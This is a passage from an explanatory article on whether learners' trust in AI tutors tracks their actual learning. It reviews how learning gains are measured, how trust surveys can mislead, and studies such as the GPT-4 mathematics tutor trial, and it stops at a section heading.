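# Trust in AI tutors and actual learning: whether the two move together, and the risks of training a tutor to be trusted

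## AI tutors, learning gains and two questions about trust

An AI tutor is software that helps people learn by explaining, asking questions, giving hints or commenting on their work. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that writes text in reply to text. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, from Stanford University's SCALE education research initiative, cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school.

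Developers, schools and researchers often judge AI tutors by asking learners whether they trust the tutor or find it useful. These ratings may mislead, because the tutors people trust may not be the ones that teach them the most. A tutor that hands over clear, confident answers could be easy to trust but teach very little. A company that trained its tutor to earn trust might then improve its survey results while making the teaching worse. Testing whether this happens requires defining what counts as learning and choosing the right comparison.

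### Kinds of AI tutor

Rule-based tutoring systems are the oldest kind of AI tutor. Researchers began building "cognitive tutors" in the early 1980s, at first to test a theory of human cognition. Programmers write rules for the steps a student might take through a problem. The software checks each of the student's steps against those rules, immediately marks it right or wrong, and offers a prewritten hint. It cannot discuss anything outside its rules, but it also cannot make up a false explanation, as language models sometimes do.

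A general chatbot works in almost the opposite way. The learner starts every exchange and decides what kind of help it will provide. ChatGPT will explain photosynthesis or write the pupil's essay about it, depending on the request. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the tutoring research group Stanford NSSA, describes these tools as often working as "homework helpers or answer engines".

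Developers can also instruct a chatbot to hint rather than answer. They add standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation, and may leave the underlying language model unchanged. One example is Khanmigo, the tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested a version "configured to coach rather than give answers". Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, told the models to teach each concept so that the student could solve similar problems alone, and "not to hand over answers".

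A developer can rewrite the instructions in a tutor's prompt in an afternoon. Fine-tuning means training the model further, so that the wanted behaviour no longer depends on instructions. Google fine-tuned its LearnLM model for teaching, and the human tutors who supervised it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) praised the Socratic questions it drafted, which lead a student towards an answer. This kind of training needs some signal of which replies are better than others, and a developer could choose learners' trust as that signal.

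### Measuring a learning gain

A learning gain is the improvement in what a person can do without help. The basic method is to test students before and after teaching, using tests of the same difficulty. If a student gets *x* percent right before and *y* percent right after, the gain is *y* − *x* percentage points. Northcutt and colleagues did this with 27-question tests modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions, with an hour of tutoring in between.

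Subtracting pre-test scores from post-test scores can overstate a tutor's effect, though. In that trial, a comparison group with no tutoring reviewed their marked pre-test, watched videos unrelated to the exam, and still improved by 7.8 percentage points. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 points more. Without the comparison group, a reader would have credited the tutors with the full gain of roughly 14 points.

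The comparison group also has to resemble the tutored one. If students choose for themselves, the keen ones may pick the tutor, and the effect of their keenness will be mistaken for the effect of good teaching. Random assignment prevents this, but the groups can still differ by chance. In StudentBench, the students assigned a human tutor for maths started at 45% correct, against 53% in the untutored group, so the researchers adjusted for starting scores. They also varied which of two test papers students took first, so that an easier second paper would not be mistaken for learning.

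The final test must be unassisted because a pupil can score well with a tutor's help without learning anything. In an invented example, a pupil learning to add fractions gets 4 out of 10 on a pre-test. She then pastes her homework problems into a general chatbot and gets 9 out of 10. The next day, working alone on paper, she gets 4 again. Her assisted performance, the score while the tutor was available, was excellent, but her learning gain was zero. A classmate who also started at 4 works with a tutor that only gives hints, struggles to 6 on the homework, and gets 7 on the paper test. Judging the two tutors by homework scores would therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

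Real students show a similar pattern. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had AI write for them submitted highly rated essays but had lost that advantage a week later, when everyone wrote alone. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were few such students and they chose how to use the AI. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026) reported that, across studies of schoolchildren, gains seen with AI available "can weaken or disappear" once students work without it.

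A delayed test can show whether learning lasts. Contractor and Reyes let some of their 211 undergraduates use AI to study an unfamiliar topic, then tested everyone unaided, once immediately and once about a week later. The group with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, though the second difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

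Studies that meet even most of these conditions are rare. For its March review, Stanford SCALE found 20 good causal studies of AI in education among more than 800 papers. In its November update, it counted 52 and still called the evidence sparse.

### Effect sizes and correlations

A six-point difference can be large on one exam and small on another. To compare results across tests, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 60th percentile, ahead of about 60 in every 100 students.

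That is large by the standards of education, though it may sound modest. Contractor and Reyes, whose 7.2 points came to 0.28 SD, compare their result with a median of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, 0.29 SD for structured tutoring by humans, and an average of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies of AI and learning. Effects can also be negative. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same university course, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

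In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the AI group's lead fell by nearly half in percentage points over the week, but only from 0.28 to 0.21 in standard deviations. Scores on the later test, which had ten questions instead of five, were less spread out, so each percentage point equalled a larger fraction of a standard deviation.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of the two quantities lie exactly on a rising line; at 0, there is no straight-line relation; at −1, the points lie exactly on a falling line. It is easy to read too much into values in between. Suppose trust and learning correlate at 0.4 in a large class, with both following a bell curve. About 63% of the students in the top half for trust would also be in the top half for learning, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Trust would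 still be a poor way to guess how much any one student had learned, and the correlation would not show what caused the relation.

### Comparing learners and comparing tutors

The claim that trust tracks learning can mean two things. One is that, among learners who use the same tutor, those who trust it more also learn more from it. The other is that the tutor designs people trust more also teach more. The two claims sound alike, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Here are six invented learners, three with a tutor that gives answers and three with a tutor that gives hints.

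| Tutor | Learner | Trust (1–5) | Learning gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | A | 3 | 2 |
| Gives answers | B | 4 | 4 |
| Gives answers | C | 5 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **4** | **4** |
| Gives hints | D | 1 | 8 |
| Gives hints | E | 2 | 10 |
| Gives hints | F | 3 | 12 |
| **Average** | | **2** | **10** |

Look at either tutor alone and trust tracks learning perfectly: each extra point of trust goes with two more points of gain, and *r* is 1. Compare the tutors and the relation turns over, because the one people trust more teaches less. Pool all six learners and the correlation comes out at about −0.38, which describes neither situation. (Other numbers would give the opposite mismatch, with the more trusted tutor teaching more while trust predicted nothing among its own users.)

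Trust and learning can be correlated among one tutor's users for reasons that have little to do with the tutor. Able students may find its explanations easier to follow, and so both trust it and learn. Students who notice themselves improving may come to trust it. Trust may also make people follow good advice, which would be useful to know. But a developer controls the tutor's design and has little control over who uses it, so deciding what to optimise requires a comparison between tutors. In the invented case, a developer who saw the perfect correlation and shipped the more trusted design would leave learners six points worse off on average.

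StudentBench shows the same gap in real data, for activity rather than trust. In the maths sessions, with the tutor held fixed, students who wrote more messages got more practice problems right, and students who got more practice problems right gained more. But when Northcutt and colleagues compared the 13 maths tutors, the average number of messages students wrote to a tutor had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with their average gain. This comparison has only 13 data points, however many students each tutor taught, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. There may be no relation among tutors, or there may be a moderate one that the sample is too small to detect.

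Most studies compare far fewer than thirteen tutors, and many that compare designs don't test what students can do without help. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), programming students rated general-purpose AI as more helpful than a tool that only guided them, but their work with it was not significantly better. The study did not test what they could do on their own afterwards, so it can't show which tool taught them more.

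### Why anyone asks about trust

Learning is slow and expensive to test. Oreopoulos and Low's trial of Khanmigo ran for two years in 18 schools and found an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year. Northcutt and colleagues, who measured only immediate gains, point out that language models improve so fast that a tutor can be out of date before a study of long-term retention is published.

Comparing two tutors takes many students, even when learning is tested immediately. Individual gains in StudentBench had a standard deviation of about 16 points. By the usual formula, a researcher would need around a thousand students per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. At StudentBench's rate of $50 per session, that one comparison would cost about $100,000 in fees.

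Asking students whether they trust a tutor or find it useful costs almost nothing and gives results the same day. StudentBench asked each student, before the post-test, how helpful the tutor had been. The top-rated tutor was rated significantly more helpful than 6 of the other 11. The learning gains of the same 12 tutors, with about 160 sessions each, ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the researchers could not rule out that all 12 taught equally well. Developers can therefore rank tutors by their ratings even when test results don't separate them, but that ranking may not reflect how well the tutors teach.

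Researchers often use a proxy, a measure that stands in for the thing they care about because it is easier to obtain. Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft, in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), note that many early studies measured motivation and engagement, which matter to learning but "are not measures of acquired skill". Data for such proxies can also be incomplete. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 2,019 of 4,898 students responded when asked for their views.

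The best reason to care about trust is that people may not use a tutor they distrust, and they can't learn from a tutor they don't use. Low use is a serious problem in practice. In the Khanmigo trial, the median student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised. There is some evidence that trust and use go together. In *Engagement Intensity as a Learner-Modeling Signal for Adaptive AI Ethics Instruction*, Oh, Talton and Bui (2026) surveyed 93 young bioscience researchers and found correlations of 0.37 and 0.41 between how often they reported using language models and how far they trusted them, as measured by two single-sentence items. They surveyed the participants only once, so the results don't show whether trust led to use or use led to trust.

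## Stated trust and perceived usefulness: what surveys measure

Researchers usually measure trust by asking students how much they agree with each statement in a list, often on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and averaging the answers. Two researchers can both report "trust in AI" after asking quite different questions.

### What the questions ask

Stated trust is how reliable or trustworthy a learner says a tutor is. Surveys often take their questions from a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems of any kind. In *SRLAgent*, Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2025) adapted it for a learning game, with items such as "I can trust the System" and "I am wary of the System". Another twelve-item scale, in *The impact of teachers’ innovative teaching behaviors*, includes "This AI system is dependable in supporting my learning".

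Perceived usefulness is a learner's belief that the tutor helps with studying. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) measures it with a simple item, "I find the AI tutor useful." Satisfaction is how much the learner liked the experience. A student can enjoy a session without having an opinion about the tutor's accuracy, or even while doubting its facts.

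Students give different answers to these questions when the wording is clear. Randombage, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 medical students in Sri Lanka about learning with ChatGPT under a teacher's guidance (*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*). On five-point scales, ease of use averaged 4.19 and satisfaction 3.91, but trust in the AI's accuracy only 3.27.

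Reliance is what a learner does with the tutor's output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it. Measuring it requires observing learners, as Pitts, Rani and Mildort did in *Trust And Reliance On AI In Education* with an assistant that sometimes gave programming students deliberately wrong advice. A questionnaire can only collect students' descriptions of their own habits. One item from *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* reads, "I feel that completing tasks becomes more difficult when I do not use AI". A student might agree because she has stopped thinking for herself or because the tool is good.

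Questionnaires mix up trust and usefulness. In the *Experience Report*, "The AI tutor responded reliably to my inputs" counts towards usefulness, though trust questions normally ask about reliability. In the study of AI dependence, "I believe that AI can provide valuable support in most situations" counts towards trust, though it is about usefulness. When researchers then find that trust and usefulness go together, this is partly because people answer similar questions similarly. *AI information encounters and university students' digital burnout* cites a definition of AI trust that includes depending on the AI's decisions, so anyone who relies on a chatbot counts as partly trusting it.

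Scoring can lose information too. On the scale that Ge and colleagues used, researchers reverse the marks for negative items, so a 6 out of 7 for "I am wary of the System" becomes a 2. A student who marks 6 for both that item and "I can trust the System" therefore averages 4 on the two, the same as a student who marks 4 for both because she has no opinion. But Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, point out that distrust can exist alongside trust. It is sensible to believe that a language model is usually right but needs checking, yet this attitude can produce the same average as indifference. Even more information is lost when a total covers more topics. The questionnaire in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) combines attitude, trust, social influence, fairness, usefulness and ease of use into a score out of 96, so a pupil who trusts ChatGPT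 but finds it awkward to use could get the same total as one who finds it easy to use but doubts everything it produces.

A general trust question also averages over tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that university students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and for generating citations. Yet overall trust correlated most strongly with confidence in its referencing, a known weakness.

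### Use without trust

A student who thinks ChatGPT gets a lot wrong may still ask it for help every night, so her stated trust is low but her use is high. Her reliance could be high or low, depending on whether she copies the answers or checks each one against the textbook. Her classmate would believe whatever his teacher told him, but he never asks. Although his trust is high, his reliance can't be observed because he has received no advice to accept or reject.

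Both students resemble people described in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews of 60 to 75 minutes with eight computer science graduate students. Participants compared pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a person and one from an AI, with errors in some of them. They judged pairs first without labels, then in two more rounds, one with correct labels and one with the labels swapped. After each comparison, they picked an explanation and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, thinking aloud throughout.

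The students trusted teachers and teaching assistants more than AI but said they avoided asking them for help. One praised the teaching assistants' knowledge and added, "I don't want to bother them." Another, who called AI "terrible at math", said it was the only option for someone stuck at 2 a.m. A third knew that AI makes mistakes but could check it without anyone judging her, "so I use it way more than I probably should." Pal and colleagues conclude that beliefs about competence drive trust, while convenience and privacy drive reliance.

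Eight interviews can show that this combination exists and that these students had understandable reasons for it, but not how common it is. Even if the eight had been a random sample and four had described the pattern, the true share of students could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited volunteers through class forums and referrals. Pal and colleagues also use "reliance" mostly to mean how often students say they turn to AI. The interviews don't show whether students who use it too much also believe it too much.

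This evidence is not enough to suggest that trust and reliance operate independently. In larger surveys, Oh and colleagues found that bioscience researchers who trust AI more tend to use it more, and Bouyzourn and Birch found the same among university students. These results are compatible with those of Pal and colleagues, who compared two sources of help, teachers and AI, while the surveys compared people's attitudes to one source. A student can trust her teacher more than ChatGPT and still ask ChatGPT more often, even if the students who trust ChatGPT most are also its heaviest users.

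The computer science students in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) reported using chatbots regularly for study, but their trust ranged from moderate to sceptical. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), one student scored zero without ChatGPT and nearly full marks with it, but still distrusted its output. That distrust is reasonable, since a student can submit correct code without understanding it. Another participant reported trusting ChatGPT because they were uncomfortable with the programming language: "I have to trust." Two more trusted its suggestions because the language's built-in checker could verify them, so their trust was in the checker.

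### The technology acceptance model

Much survey research on educational AI uses the technology acceptance model, which Davis introduced in 1989 to explain why people take up new software. In the model, people's views of how useful the software is and how easy it is to use shape their attitude to it. Attitude and perceived usefulness then shape their intention to use it, and that intention should predict whether they do.

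Researchers often add their own factors to the standard technology acceptance model (TAM). In *Extended TAM based acceptance of AI-Powered ChatGPT for supporting metacognitive self-regulated learning*, Dahri, Yahaya and colleagues (2024) added trust, enjoyment, social influence and perceived intelligence, among others. They gave 300 trainee teachers in Malaysia an activity with ChatGPT and then a questionnaire. They reported high acceptance of ChatGPT and found that trust was one of the influences on it.

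This is a reasonable way to study payroll software, where the main difficulty is getting staff to use the program. Pupils have to use a tutor to learn from it, but they can also use it without learning. A chatbot that writes pupils' essays would do very well at every link in Davis's chain, because pupils would find it useful and easy to use, like it, and intend to keep using it. The *Experience Report* found a correlation of 0.79 between intention to use an AI tutor again and agreement that "The AI tutor does what I want without issues," but a student with homework due may want the tutor to give her the answers.

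Some surveys ask about something closer to learning. *Psychological Factors Influencing University Students' Trust in AI-Based Learning Assistants* (2025) summarises studies in which students who judge an assistant to be competent and useful report more trust, stronger intentions to keep using it and more support for their learning. Trust can strongly predict such answers. In *Trust, ethical, and learning impact of artificial intelligence feedback in English education*, the standardised coefficient linking trust in AI feedback to engagement with it was 0.779. But the learners reported their own engagement, in the same survey that measured their trust.

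In a careful survey, Pitts and Motamedi asked whether students trust chatbots as they would a person or as they would a machine. Human-like trust covers ability, benevolence and integrity, while system-like trust covers functionality, helpfulness and reliability. They showed undergraduates a short video about ChatGPT, then asked them to agree or disagree with statements presented in random order, and analysed 229 complete responses. The outcomes were enjoyment, perceived usefulness, willingness to depend on a chatbot and intention to use one.

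They expected human-like trust to matter more than system-like trust for all four outcomes. It did matter more for willingness to depend, with a coefficient of 0.54 against 0.38. This means that among students with equal system-like trust, each extra SD of human-like trust predicts 0.54 SD more willingness to depend. But system-like trust was the stronger predictor of usefulness and intention to use, and human-like trust had no detectable effect of its own on intention.

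The two kinds of trust were hard to separate. They correlated at 0.82, and Pitts and Motamedi acknowledge that the scales may overlap. In an ordinary regression, a correlation that high makes the uncertainty around each coefficient about 1.8 times as large as it would be if the predictors were unrelated. System-like trust correlated even more closely with perceived usefulness, at 0.84. But students rated chatbots higher on functionality than on integrity. Average scores ranged from 3.57 to 4.00 out of 5 for the functionality statements and from 2.83 to 3.11 for the integrity statements.

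These findings don't show whether students who trust chatbots learn more. Pitts and Motamedi asked about chatbots in general, and all four outcomes were opinions or intentions. Adding the question "How much did you learn?" wouldn't fix this, because the answer would also be an opinion.

### Why two answers from one questionnaire can agree

Some people give high ratings on any questionnaire, and others like AI and rate everything about it highly. Either habit raises both a person's trust score and their self-reported learning, even if the two have no real connection. Researchers call this common-method or shared-method bias, because the same method produced both scores.

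A student's trust score can be written as *T* = *t* + *m* and her self-reported learning as *L* = *l* + *m*, where *t* is her actual trust, *l* is her actual learning, and *m* is her general tendency to give high ratings. If *t*, *l* and *m* are unrelated and *m* accounts for a share *s* of the variance in each score, the correlation between *T* and *L* is *s*. So if *m* accounts for 40% of the variance, a large survey will find a correlation of about 0.4 between trust and learning even when the two are unrelated. Replacing *L* with a test score, which doesn't include *m*, reduces the correlation to zero.

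It is hard to tell from a survey alone how large *s* is. That matters for Liu and Zhou (2026), who report in *AI-assisted task-based language learning and English proficiency* that trust in AI strengthens the benefit of AI-assisted learning. They analysed questionnaires from 412 undergraduates at four Chinese universities. Students who reported more AI-assisted learning also reported better English, and the relation was steeper among those who trusted AI more. The slope rose by 0.057 for each extra SD of trust, a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.027). Trust and proficiency correlated at 0.53.

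This apparently positive result is based on students' own ratings, not an English test. Liu and Zhou measured proficiency with five statements such as "I can effectively express my ideas in English during academic activities." They also measured AI-assisted learning by opinion, with statements such as "AI-supported tasks help me practice English in realistic communication situations", which is close to perceived usefulness. All three quantities came from the same students on the same form, so a confident student could score high on all of them without having learned any English from an AI.

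Liu and Zhou did check for shared-method bias. They used Harman's test, which asks whether a single underlying factor accounts for more than half of the variance across all the answers. It accounted for 34%, so the survey passed. But the threshold is generous. If a general leaning made up a third of the variance in every answer, the survey could still pass, and the leaning would create correlations of a third or more between unrelated scales. Liu and Zhou themselves note that the test has recognised limitations. They also estimated how closely trust and proficiency would correlate without random error in the answers, and got 0.857, not far below the 0.90 at which they would have doubted that the scales measured different things. (The standard correction applied to their 0.53 gives only about 0.65, so the two figures fit together poorly.)

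### Trust beside right and wrong answers

Marking students' answers gives a measure of performance that doesn't come from the same survey as their trust ratings, though the results still depend on the details of the study. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, gave 31 graduate students verbal reasoning questions like those on the GRE. The students answered four alone and then 16 with a chatbot. A researcher secretly operated the chatbot, sending prewritten replies in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, long explanations, badly ordered lists and vague hints. Every student saw all four styles.

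Afterwards, students who had noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (rank correlation 0.62). But the share of questions they got right was not significantly correlated with either reported damage to trust (0.13) or reported harm to learning (−0.21). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues call this a "perception-performance disconnect" and write that performance "remained unaffected".

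With 31 people, though, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.46, a range that includes a weak negative relation, no relation and a useful positive one. No group used a consistent chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether inconsistency affected performance. Students were asked about trust with the question "Did inconsistencies in the AI's responses affect your trust in the information provided?" This covers only loss of trust, so a student who never trusted the chatbot and one who trusted it throughout could both answer "none at all". The wording may even have suggested to students that they had lost trust. Most had rarely noticed any inconsistency, yet the average answer was 3.35 out of 5. Their accuracy was also assisted performance, because they had the chatbot's help with all 16 questions and took no test on their own afterwards.

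Randombage and colleagues tested 87 medical students before and after teaching. Of these, 59 used ChatGPT in a session with a teacher and 28 used it by themselves. The median score rose from 4 to 7 out of 10 in both groups, though some of the rise may come from familiarity, since the questions were the same both times. The researchers also asked about trust, but they reported the average trust rating separately from the test results, so the results don't show whether students who reported more trust also improved more.

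Ge and colleagues came closer to comparing tutor designs. They randomly assigned 45 first-year university students in China to learn about AI agents in one of three ways. One group watched a video, another explored the same material in a version of Minecraft, and the third used the full SRLAgent, which added planning tools and AI tutors to the game. All three groups took a 12-question knowledge test and a trust questionnaire before and after half an hour of learning.

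| Group | Students | Trust afterwards (1–7) | Average knowledge gain (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 15 | 4.62 | 1.73 |
| Game without the AI tutors | 14 | 4.52 | 2.53 |
| Full SRLAgent | 16 | 4.91 | 1.69 |

The most trusted design had the smallest gain and the least trusted had the largest. Ge and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and suggest that students may have relied too heavily on the AI's support. A critic of trust ratings would predict this pattern, but the data are far too weak to establish it. The differences in trust could easily have arisen by chance. Based on the published gains and their spread, the true gain from the full version could be anywhere from nearly a point higher to about two and a half points lower than the gain from the plain game.

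Students first answered the trust questions before using any of the systems, so those answers can't describe trust in the tutor they later used. The paper also reports the same test result, *t* = 1.59 and *p* = 0.123, for both knowledge and engagement. The published engagement scores give roughly that value, so the knowledge result may be a copying error. Ge and colleagues had the data to check whether students who trusted SRLAgent more also learned more, but they don't report that correlation.

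In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 adults who believed a psychological myth, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Each participant rated how true the myth was from 0 to 100. One group then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it, one read a textbook-style passage correcting it, and one chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as dogs and cats. Everyone then rated the myth again without help. The drop in their ratings is a kind of learning gain, though a narrow one, since someone can give up a false belief without being able to explain the true one.

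Participants also rated their trust in generative AI on a single seven-point item. Across all participants, the correlation between trust and the fall in belief was 0.04. After Corbett and Tangen adjusted for people's group, familiarity with AI and use of it, each extra point of trust went with 2.1 points more correction. The plausible range was −0.2 to 4.5, so there may be a small positive link or none.

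That near-zero correlation is limited evidence about tutoring because only a third of the participants had a tutor. Another third read a passage without using a chatbot, and the rest talked to one that wasn't designed to teach. Trust in AI had little chance to help either of those groups learn, so combining all three would dilute any real link among the people with a tutor. Corbett and Tangen also asked about trust after the session, when the experience could already have changed it.

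The session did change trust in AI. People who had talked to either chatbot trusted AI about half a point more than people who had read the passage. The gap between the two chatbots was only 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Yet average belief in the myth was 51 out of 100 after the conversation that challenged it, against 86 after the unrelated chat, so the extra trust evidently required no teaching. This is an extreme contrast, because nobody would sell a chatbot that talks about pets as a psychology tutor, and the trust question was about AI in general rather than the particular chatbot.

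## Feeling of learning and actual learning

Perceived learning is a learner's own estimate of how much she has learned. Like trust in a tutor, it can be a poor guide to actual learning. A student knows more about her own mind than about how a language model works, but she can't inspect her memory directly. She has to judge it by cues available while she studies, and some of those cues are misleading.

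### Why ease feels like mastery

One such cue is how easily she takes in the material, which psychologists call processing fluency. It is often reliable. Someone who reads a French newspaper quickly, for example, probably knows French. The cue fails when something other than knowledge makes the material easy. Suppose a student reads a chatbot's worked solution to a quadratic equation. Each line follows from the one above, so she agrees with every step and ends up feeling that she understands quadratics. But she only had to recognise each step as correct. In the exam she will have to produce the steps herself, which she hasn't yet tried to do.

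Effort can mislead her in the other direction. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down and cause more mistakes during practice but help them remember later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall a passage instead of rereading it. In a 2006 experiment, Roediger and Karpicke found that students who reread a text remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but less after a week. The rereaders had also been more confident that they would remember it.

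The Bjorks call a difficulty "desirable" only if learners can overcome it by doing the kind of thinking they need to practise. A pupil who can't multiply fractions will gain little from struggling with algebra that depends on it, and a confusing explanation takes more effort to follow without teaching more. A student who is struggling may not be able to tell which kind of difficulty she is facing, so her discomfort doesn't show whether a tutor is teaching her well or badly.

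### Physics lectures and student ratings

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared two ways of teaching the same physics at Harvard. They randomly divided the students in two introductory courses between two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, students in one room listened to a fluent lecture and filled in the answers on a handout as the instructor solved example problems. Students in the other room tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, on fluids, so all 149 students experienced both.

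At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials. After the active classes, students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test than after the lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower. They also said they would rather have all their physics classes taught as lectures.

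This experiment compared teaching designs, as a developer choosing between tutors must. Anyone who chose by the students' ratings would have picked the worse design. Deslauriers and colleagues conclude that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning less. Students gave other reasons in follow-up interviews, described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. They complained that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

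Students took the tests straight after class, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasted. They also met the new format abruptly, in the twelfth week of a course they had got used to. Deslauriers and colleagues cite other research in which students came to like active learning more over a semester when teachers explained its purpose. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. That may be good advice, but it creates a problem for judging lessons by their ratings, because the explanation could raise the ratings even if the lesson taught no more.

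Universities have long used student ratings to judge teachers. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) combined studies of courses whose sections had different teachers but the same exam. Earlier reviews of such studies had found that students of better-rated teachers did moderately better. Uttl and colleagues found that this result came mainly from small studies, and that across all the studies there was no significant correlation between ratings and learning. In *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019), a news report on the physics experiment, Deslauriers says that student evaluations seem "completely uncorrelated with actual learning".

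Defenders of student ratings reply that teachers who share a syllabus and an exam may differ too little for a clear correlation to appear, and that one exam measures only part of what a good teacher does. Both points give reason to doubt that the true correlation is exactly zero, but neither is evidence that it is high. A correlation of zero would still differ from the result in the physics classes, where ratings and test scores moved in opposite directions.

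### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics.

In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was similar to a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, and independent graders marked the work.

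The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to help with the current problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt. That prompt included each problem's correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer. Because the school assigned students to their ordinary classes at random, the researchers could compare whole classes fairly.

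| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Unassisted exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 13.7 points higher (48%) | 5.4 points lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 points higher (127%) | 0.4 points lower (no detectable difference) |

The percentages look large partly because the starting scores were low. In a simpler comparison planned before the study, GPT Base lowered exam scores by 3.5 points instead of 5.4. Either way, students with GPT Base did better than the textbook group while they had the chatbot but scored lower on the exam without it.

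GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems. But wrong answers don't seem to explain most of the loss. Students scored lower on practice problems where GPT Base made more reasoning errors, yet those errors had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors, even though students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues infer that students were copying answers. If they are right, a newer model that solved every problem correctly would raise practice scores further but might not help with the exam.

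Students' messages support this explanation. Those with GPT Base most often asked for the answer or pasted in the question. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and by the fourth session they most often opened with an attempted answer. Yet this better behaviour only brought them level with classmates who had used a textbook.

After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned from the session, how well they had done in the exam, and how useful the practice had been. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, gives the full results. Students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than the textbook group but didn't report learning significantly less or performing significantly worse. Students who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group, though they hadn't, and rated the practice as more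 useful.

Students in the GPT Base group may have sensed some or even all of their exam loss, so the result is overstated a little when it is summarised, as it often is, as students failing to notice the loss. They rated their own learning 0.08 lower than the textbook group rated theirs, on a scale where one unit is roughly one SD of opinion. The plausible range, from 0.24 lower to 0.08 higher, includes a drop as large as the exam loss of about 0.2 SD. The evidence that they didn't notice the loss is clearer in their ratings of their exam performance, which were only 0.02 lower, with a range from 0.17 lower to 0.13 higher.

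Students who practised with GPT Base would also have found it hard to notice a loss, because they never saw how they would have done after the same session with a textbook and could only have imagined it. The Harvard students' ratings were wrong even though they had sat through both kinds of class.

The ratings were more useful for comparing the two tutors. GPT Tutor got higher average ratings than GPT Base for learning, exam performance and usefulness, and its students also did better in the exam. However, the researchers tested each tutor's ratings only against the textbook group's, so the difference in ratings between the tutors could be due to chance. The ratings also didn't show that neither tutor improved on a textbook.

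Students with either tutor were also willing to give up more exam time for the AI's help, about two minutes more for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students may overvalue the tools. The question may also have measured something other than how much students thought they had learned, since a student who knew that a chatbot had taught her nothing might still want it in an exam to give her the answers.

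### A gain that went unfelt

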